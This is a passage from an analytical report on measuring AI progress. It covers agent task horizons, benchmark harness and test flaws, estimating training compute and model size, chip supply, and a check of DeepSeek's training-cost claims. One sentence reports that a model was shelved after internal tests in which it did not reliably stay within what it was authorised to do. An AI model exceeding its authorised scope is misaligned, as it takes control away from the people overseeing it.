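Naam uses these data to argue that the popular charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks of about 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upwards for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and the ECI are 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his figure for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

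His conclusion about growth depends heavily on the 80% threshold. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to those figures, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
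| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% values are less certain because they come from extrapolating the curve well below two hours, though the October value happens to match Naam's.

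The gap in level is also smaller at 50%, where METR's 16 hours is about seven times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. METR had expected a difference of this kind, because it times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project can be up to 10 times faster. That could explain most of a sevenfold gap but not a 33-fold one. Models newer than Mythos Preview probably have longer benchmark horizons, so the true gap at 50% may be wider.

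Naam's claim that high benchmark scores don't carry over fully to ordinary work is better supported. In November, Kelly Hong at Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its index. But benchmarks are better for measuring change because their tasks stay fixed, while company data show more about usefulness at a given moment.

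### Test software and faulty questions

A model's score also depends on its *harness*, the software around it in a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

- 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different developers.
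- 99.9% with an adapter that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its memory.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score. The score is genuine, and the software company MindStudio points out that testing a model with the memory features it normally has in products may reflect real use better. But, as MindStudio also says, OpenAI's chart compared it with scores that older models had earned under less favourable conditions. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, scores of 62.7% and 99.9% would correspond to abilities 32 points apart under the ECI formula, more than two years of progress at the recent rate. Anyone comparing models should therefore use the standard score for all of them, or test each with its developer's best harness.

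Faulty questions can produce the opposite mistake and make progress appear to have stopped. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software problems and runs tests on their fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those audited (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 correctly might therefore score no more than about 84%.

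The best models were already close to that. Amin (2026) collected scores up to March 2026, mostly reported by the developers themselves, in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, and found that the top five coding models all scored around 80%, within 1.3 points of one another. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that coding ability had levelled off. Some models had also seen the problems in training, according to OpenAI's audit, and could pass a faulty test by remembering the expected answer. Scores could therefore be too low for one model and too high for another.

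### Models the public cannot see

All these measures depend on access, and developers don't release everything they build. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Someone who knew only that the model hadn't been released could have suspected a failed training run, as people did with Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024.

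The delay between finishing a model and releasing it distorts the measured trend only if the delay changes, because a constant delay shifts every point by the same amount. If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in that year. At a steady true rate of 14 points a year, the public index would rise by only 10.5, and progress would appear to have slowed when it hadn't.

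Including unreleased models can also raise the apparent rate of progress. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In September, Naam (2026) had argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the data showed no runaway acceleration. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support a steady pace with one jump, at Mythos, but says the internal models rule it out. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the internal models add less certainty than Zvi suggests.

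Pauses in training are a separate problem because they delay the progress itself. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its RL training for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards, as it described in *Path to Astra*. Even if a pause like that slowed the index, the slowdown would not show what more compute could have achieved.

A gap in releases is weak evidence of a technical limit. The evidence would be stronger if a developer trained a larger model as planned and found it no better than its predecessor. OpenAI's loss figures come closer to this than any release date does, because they include an unreleased model.

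## Estimating training compute from outside

To tell whether a better model came from more compute, outsiders need to know how much compute the developer used, which the leading companies rarely disclose. Outsiders can estimate it in two standard ways, from the model and its training data or from the hardware. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in July 2024, for anyone to apply both methods to the same training run.

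### Counting from the model

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

As with the Chinchilla formula, the 6 stands for operations per parameter for each token. According to Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few percent of them, so the formula has to count *active* parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and gets 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters instead would give a figure about 31 times too high. Qwen3-8B is far smaller than Trinity Large but took more compute (1.7 × 10²⁴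 FLOP) because Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

The formula works well for pretraining but not for RL training, in which the model also generates the answers that the software grades. Developers rarely disclose how many tokens these answers contain.

### Counting from the hardware

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the 405B model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second, at the 16-bit precision common in training. At full speed, those hours would have supplied:

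(3.084 × 10⁷) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Dividing 3.8 × 10²⁵ by this gives 0.35, so the two methods agree if utilisation was about 35%. Meta reports 38% to 43%, on up to 16,000 chips. At 40%, pretraining would have needed about 26.7 million hours, 4 million fewer than the model card lists. Restarts after hardware failures and training after pretraining could plausibly account for the difference.

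When a developer discloses only its hardware, outsiders have to guess the utilisation. The *Deep Ignorance* team measured 56% on its own runs. Applying that rate to the much larger Llama 3.1 405B run would overestimate its compute by 62%. Utilisation is even harder to estimate for RL training, because generating answers keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. Even specialists have little evidence to go on. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For RL, their main text gives 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%.

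### Inferring the size of closed models

Without parameter counts or chip-hours, outsiders have looked for indirect signs of a closed model's size.

Price and speed are one sign of a model's size. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so a larger model costs more to run and is usually slower. But the price also includes a profit margin. If a developer charges $10 per million tokens, its costs are $2 at a margin of 80% and $5 at a margin of 50%, so the same price could fit two models that differ in size by a factor of 2.5. Newer chips, or software that serves more customers at once, can also make a model cheaper and faster to run without making it smaller. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, quoted by the independent analyst Thompson (2026), estimated that OpenAI's o1 has around 200 billion parameters, but warned that he could easily be off by a factor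 of two.

Analysts can also estimate a closed model's size or training compute from its benchmark scores. They plot the scores of open models against their known size or compute and read off the value that matches the closed model's score. This works badly when developers learn to get higher scores from the same resources. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured this for several tests. In the table, a fit of 1 would mean that size fully explains the differences in score.

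| Test | Fit between score and model size (R²) | Monthly rise in score at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.52 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (academic reasoning) | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.90 | 0.03 |

A model released a year later would score about 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond without being any larger. Compute estimates based on benchmark scores can be wrong for the same reason. o1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the same pretraining loss. An analyst using one of the rates worked out in the previous section, 23 points per tenfold increase in compute, would have estimated that o1 used about four times as much compute as GPT-4o.

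### Estimating size from obscure facts

Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, makes use of the last row of that table. A model can't work out the year a small museum opened the way it can work out a sum, so it has to store the year in its parameters, and larger models have room for more such facts. In April 2026 he published a set of 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity and used it to estimate the size of closed models.

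The current version of the paper calibrates the method on 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The fitted line is:

share of correct answers = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, so its estimated size is 10^((0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159), or about 4,700 billion parameters (4.7 trillion), with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The 0.242 follows from Li's estimates for individual models. The line fits the open models well, with an R² of 0.91. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, he came within a factor of two for 72% of them.

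The estimate for GPT-5.5 has changed a great deal since April:

| Source | Estimated parameters in GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Li's first version | 9.7 trillion (3.2 to 28.7) |
| Independent correction | About 1.5 trillion |
| Other scoring rules that Li tried in reply | 1.9 to 10.4 trillion |
| Li's current version | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) |

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) made the correction in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* after rerunning Li's code. They found that, contrary to Li's paper, the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which helped small models. They also judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. They had little confidence in their own estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters, and took the change as evidence that the method depends too heavily on how the analyst sets it up. Li agreed in a comment that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size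 of closed models. He has since removed many faulty questions and stopped penalising wrong answers, but the interval is still wide. It may even be too narrow for GPT-5.5, since only a few of the open models have a trillion parameters or more.

Small changes in behaviour also affect the estimates, because a model that answers five percentage points fewer questions looks half as large. Li's method estimates 236 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.6 trillion for the older Opus 4.6, a gap Li attributes to newer Opus models declining to answer more often. OpenAI's loss figures give a single value for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which suggests that the two share the same pretraining, but Li's method estimates that GPT-5 is about three times as large as GPT-5.1, and his separate test for shared wrong answers classes them as different training runs.

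The method did better on xAI's models. The company's chief executive said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters, and Li's estimates are 2.1 and 2.0 trillion. Thompson had published 3 trillion for both before the disclosure. He also receives private information from several laboratories, so his success is a poor guide to how well outsiders can do with public evidence. Thompson cited the 5.3 trillion estimate for Opus 4.6 in Li's first version as support for his own figure of about 5 trillion, but Li's current estimate is less than a third of the earlier one.

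Even a correct total parameter count from Li's method would leave the compute unknown, because the formula uses active parameters. Thompson lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and 33 trillion training tokens. Its pretraining compute was therefore about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters instead would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times as much.

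### Checking against physical capacity

A developer can't use more compute than its chips can supply, so the hardware sets an upper limit even when nothing is known about the model. Analysts usually convert different chips into *H100-equivalents* by comparing their peak speed with the H100's.

Chip makers' accounts give the broadest view of total compute. Epoch AI's database of chip sales draws on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, about 16 million of these were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Customs records help show where the chips went. Epoch AI estimates on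 its *AI chips* page that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, including chips made there.

Satellite images show when builders finish a data centre and how much cooling equipment stands beside it. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips can draw, then convert that power into a number of chips. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into 103,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1,900 watts for each H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1,100 in 2025, because newer chips do more computation per watt. An analyst who applied the 2023 ratio to 2025 would underestimate OpenAI's computing capacity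 by 44%.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

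These figures set only loose limits. If OpenAI had used every chip it had at the end of 2025 for one 90-day training run, at 35% utilisation, it could have performed about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But about half its compute that year served customers. If only a tenth of the rest went to final training runs, the total for those 90 days falls to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a twentieth of the limit. Physical evidence can therefore rule out an impossible claim, but it can't show how a company divided its chips between models, experiments and customers.

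### The trend and its latest points

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, it doubles about every five months. The largest training run in Epoch's published summary is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 13 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

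The hardware method can roughly test the Grok 4 estimate. At 35% utilisation, xAI's 200,000 chips would have needed 84 days. But xAI's chart suggested that about half the compute went to RL, where utilisation is lower. At 10% utilisation, the RL half alone would have taken 146 days. Epoch AI dates the data centre's expansion to 200,000 H100-equivalents to February 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 that July, so 146 days just about fits between the two. At 5%, the RL half would have taken more than nine months, so either xAI used other chips as well or the estimate is too high.

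GPT-5 probably broke with the trend by using less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. OpenAI has not published compute figures for either model, but its loss data support this conclusion. GPT-5's loss was 0.893, compared with 0.876 for GPT-4.5. If the floor on the loss lies between 0.5 and 0.732, the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that GPT-4.5 used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-5. The real difference in pretraining was probably larger, because GPT-5 also used newer methods that lower the loss without extra compute. GPT-5's total compute could still have matched GPT-4.5's if it used a very large amount of RL.

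The drop in training compute probably comes from the shift from pretraining to RL. Developers had used so little compute for RL before 2025 that OpenAI could increase it many times over on a smaller model and still use less in total than another very large pretraining run would take. A drop between releases can therefore reflect a choice about how to use compute, and is weak evidence that scaling has stopped working.

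Few public estimates exist for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI noted in May that it had limited data on such models after early 2025. Thompson has an estimate for Claude Mythos but expects to revise it. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 to November 2026 gives a largest run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If OpenAI's capacity quadrupled again in 2026, a run that size would take about a quarter of its chips for 90 days. Such a run is physically possible, but nobody outside the companies has shown that one happened.

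### Final runs and the research behind them

All these estimates are for the training of released models. Developers also use compute to test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on research compute. For OpenAI they used Epoch AI's earlier estimates. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from the documents the companies filed before selling shares to the public in January 2026, and calculated the cost of the final runs themselves:

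cost = compute / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are approximate. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, although this figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. The shares are also based on spending rather than compute. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs would make up a larger share if measured in FLOP.

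A headline training cost that covers only the final run understates the cost of development. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the final run of Llama 3.1 405B was worth between $46 million and $93 million. If final runs took the same share of research compute at Meta as at OpenAI, the research compute behind the model would have been worth about ten times that amount, or a little over four times at MiniMax's share. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 also covers only the final run.

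Attributing all research to one model would also be wrong, because developers reuse what they learn, and competitors can reuse some of it too. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can copy methods that already work, or train on a stronger model's output, and so use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax's share is consistent with this but Z.ai's is not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

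### Whether supply limits growth

Chip supply is still growing fast, but more slowly than the largest training runs have. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

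Training runs can outgrow chip production for a while if the leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 15% to 20% of running capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works through a case in which the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. Continued fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

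The main constraint on AI chip supply has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast that the packaging shortage would shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026, and says that high-bandwidth memory had become the tighter limit. Epoch AI also reports that demand for this memory exceeded supply and that prices jumped in early 2026. Chip rental prices also rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

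There is less evidence on power. An industry analyst quoted by Longport, an investors' news service, said power was the main limit in 2025, followed by data centres, and that the bottleneck was now moving back to chip manufacturing. Developers have still built larger sites, and the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Money may also become a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so further growth would depend more on borrowing or reserves. Limited supply is already making compute scarcer and more expensive, and it will probably slow the growth of training runs within a few years. Such a slowdown would reduce how much compute developers can add, but it would not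 be evidence of how much a model gains from each addition.

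## DeepSeek's training cost claim, checked step by step

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to check most of its claim that training it cost $5.6 million. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded the company in 2023 and funded its work. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later.

### What DeepSeek claimed

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the hours that Nvidia H800 chips spent on each stage of training and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

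| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The dollar figure depends on the assumed rental price, so the underlying claim is about the number of GPU-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu use, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

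DeepSeek wrote right after the total that it excludes earlier research and experiments, which leaves out a lot. For example, V3's later training used answers from one of DeepSeek's R1-series reasoning models. DeepSeek has since reported that training one such model took about 101,000 hours, so the 5,000 hours in the table probably don't include training the model that produced those answers.

### How the figure spread

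Many who repeated the number dropped the exclusions. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts it at one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. TechSpot presented it as R1's training cost and reported that the claim had cut Nvidia's value by a record $600 billion in one day. The V3 report had been public for about a month by then, but investors reacted only after R1 made DeepSeek famous.

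Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because it left out research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek had disclosed those exclusions, so the criticism applies more to the headlines than to the report. But in the report's abstract, DeepSeek presented the hours as those for V3's "full training" without mentioning the exclusions.

### Checking the hours

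V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek says it pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at full speed the pretraining hours would have supplied:

(2.664 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Utilisation was therefore about 35%, the top of the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining on this chip. DeepSeek had an advantage, though, because it did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which these chips handle about twice as fast as 16-bit.

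The same run looks unimpressive when measured against the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumed a slower version of the H800 and estimated that the run achieved 23% of that peak. It suggested that the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much, and its answer was communication between chips. Most of V3's layers contain 256 specialised blocks called experts, spread over many chips, and each token goes to eight of them. If all this data had travelled over the network between servers, just delivering the tokens to their experts would have taken 11 days of a 55-day run, and sending the results back and adjusting the parameters would have multiplied that several times. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by computing and communicating at the same time and by making more use of nearby experts.

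*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3's GPU hours with the 30.84 million that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B, which is 11 times as many. Nearly all of that gap is explained by Llama using 11 times as many active parameters for each token, since Meta trained it on about the same amount of text. Surprisingly, V3 performed about as well as Llama or better, which Epoch AI attributes to better design and perhaps better data.

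Other developers have reported similar efficiency. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, fewer than V3 used. It also lists about 6 million H200 hours for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so Apertus's utilisation was about 30%.

In a later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.3 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the original figure to within about 0.1%. They also put the work per token at 250 billion operations. The standard formula gives 222 billion because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Using the higher count raises utilisation to 39%, the value they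 report. These figures are consistent with each other, but they all come from DeepSeek.

### What the check leaves open

Anyone can confirm V3's size. Epoch AI calculated the parameters in the experts from the model's public configuration file:

58 layers × 256 experts × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion

That accounts for nearly all of the 671 billion parameters DeepSeek reported. But outsiders can't confirm the number of training tokens, as Amodei points out in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and hours as it reported, the calculation would still give 35%, but the true cost would be $11 million.

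The check limits how wrong the claim could be. At the same efficiency, pretraining would have cost ten times as much only if DeepSeek had used 148 trillion tokens, about half the estimated stock of public human text. Lower efficiency would also raise the cost, and at 15% utilisation the stated tokens would take 6.2 million GPU hours, or $12 million. DeepSeek could therefore have understated the run's cost by a factor of two without outsiders noticing, but a true cost in the hundreds of millions is not credible. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours from its own scaling formulas, also close to DeepSeek's figure.

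### The size of DeepSeek's chip fleet

The most widely quoted challenge, SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), called the $6 million headline figure wrong. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. It believed the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Deccan Herald gave the hardware total as $1.3 billion and presented it as a correction to the training cost, the opposite of the mistake in the earlier headlines.

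A fleet of servers lasts for years, and DeepSeek shares this one with High-Flyer, which also uses it for trading. Running 10,000 H800s for a year would supply 87.6 million chip-hours, of which V3's official training would take about 3%. Patel and colleagues also object that DeepSeek's figure omits the cost of owning the hardware. But the figure uses a rental price, which normally covers that cost, so adding the purchase price would count the chips twice.

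They are right that developing V3 cost far more than the final run. If that run took the same share of research compute as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the research compute behind V3 was worth roughly $25 million to $58 million. Salaries and data would add to that.

The chip count is uncertain. SemiAnalysis does not show how it arrived at 50,000, and Amodei, who repeats the number, says he can't be sure it is true. The mix of chips matters politically because American rules had always barred sales of the H100 to China but let Nvidia sell the H800 there until October 2023. Amodei thought DeepSeek had very likely obtained some of its chips through smuggling. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls.

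Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000, which they attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". That supports the stated size of the V3 cluster, though DeepSeek could have had other clusters. Owning more chips would not change the cost of this run, because the calculation depends on the hours used.

### Amodei's comparison with Claude

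Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure but disputed what people compared it with. Many had set a single training run against the billions that American companies spend in total. He compared it with one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's" to train 9 to 12 months earlier. He then argued that V3 was no breakthrough in cost:

- The cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year, so matching Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less.
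- V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by an amount he valued at another factor of two in cost.
- On the existing trend, V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost that much, V3 was on trend, and if Sonnet cost less, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicts.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first two steps, which are both guesses. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut the cost 1.68-fold a year, not counting savings from hardware and engineering. At that rate, V3 should have cost only about three times less than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost $9 million to $10 million, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of the trend. Amodei runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend export controls, so an ordinary result for DeepSeek suited his argument. His figure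 for Sonnet is still useful. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost four to nine times as much as V3, far less than fifty times as much.

He was less convincing when he said that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories. SemiAnalysis's two totals add up to about $2.5 billion, or about $640 million a year over four years of use. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024.

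### The distillation allegation

*Distillation* means training one model on the output of another. In January 2025, media reported that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Patel and colleagues also thought that part of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models, while Amodei took no position.

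If DeepSeek's models got some of their ability from training on OpenAI's answers (distillation), that would not make the stated GPU hours wrong, because training on a token takes the same compute whoever wrote it. But the stated cost would not show how much money it takes to build such a model without a stronger one to learn from.

When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the company says that it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. It also admits that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

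Outsiders can't verify this because DeepSeek has not published the data. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the reply as convincing as anything a publication could offer. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely certain. But he thought other laboratories' results with DeepSeek's method showed that it probably worked well enough without OpenAI's answers. Those results are good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to distil R1's reasoning, but they don't rule out that it did.

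According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has since accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of collecting Claude's output on a large scale. The accusation makes the general suspicion more reasonable, but it is not evidence about OpenAI's models or about how DeepSeek trained V3.

### The $294,000 figure for R1

DeepSeek gave no training cost when it released R1. Patel and colleagues suspected that it was hiding how many chips it had. In September 2025 the company disclosed a cost of $294,000 with the *Nature* paper, and the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the hours behind it:

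| Step | Chips × hours | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reported that training the model had "cost just $294,000". But this pays only for turning V3 into R1. With V3 included, the total is $5.87 million. The figure also leaves out preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a model of 30 billion parameters.

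Outsiders have tested this claim less thoroughly than the one for V3. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that R1's extra training had cost about $1 million, based on 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero. But the disclosed 198 hours on 512 chips allow at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, even at full 16-bit speed. Epoch AI had taken the number of answers per training step from an earlier DeepSeek paper and called this its largest uncertainty, so its estimate is more likely to be wrong than DeepSeek's hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a similar RL cost from MiniMax, which reported about 258,000 H800 hours and $530,000 for its M1 model.

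### What outsiders could repeat

Because DeepSeek published its models' parameters and described its methods, other teams could run the models on different hardware and train them further. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how Huawei engineers prepared to run V3 and R1 on their company's chips. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running a newer DeepSeek model on four AMD accelerators at about 1,300 output tokens a second across 64 simultaneous requests. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers further training of the V4 models on Huawei hardware, in which all the parameters could be adjusted.

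None of this work tests DeepSeek's claim about the original training cost. Outsiders can't repeat V3's pretraining exactly without the data. But a laboratory with enough H800s could time some training steps on any text and check whether a trillion tokens take 180,000 chip-hours, as DeepSeek says. It would still have to rely on DeepSeek's figure for the total number of tokens.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

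DeepSeek published the parameters of its V4 models too, along with their design and the amount of training text. But the abstract and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give neither chip-hours nor a dollar cost, though DeepSeek had put both in the introduction to its V3 report. Outsiders can make a rough estimate by assuming the same chips, efficiency and rent as for V3:

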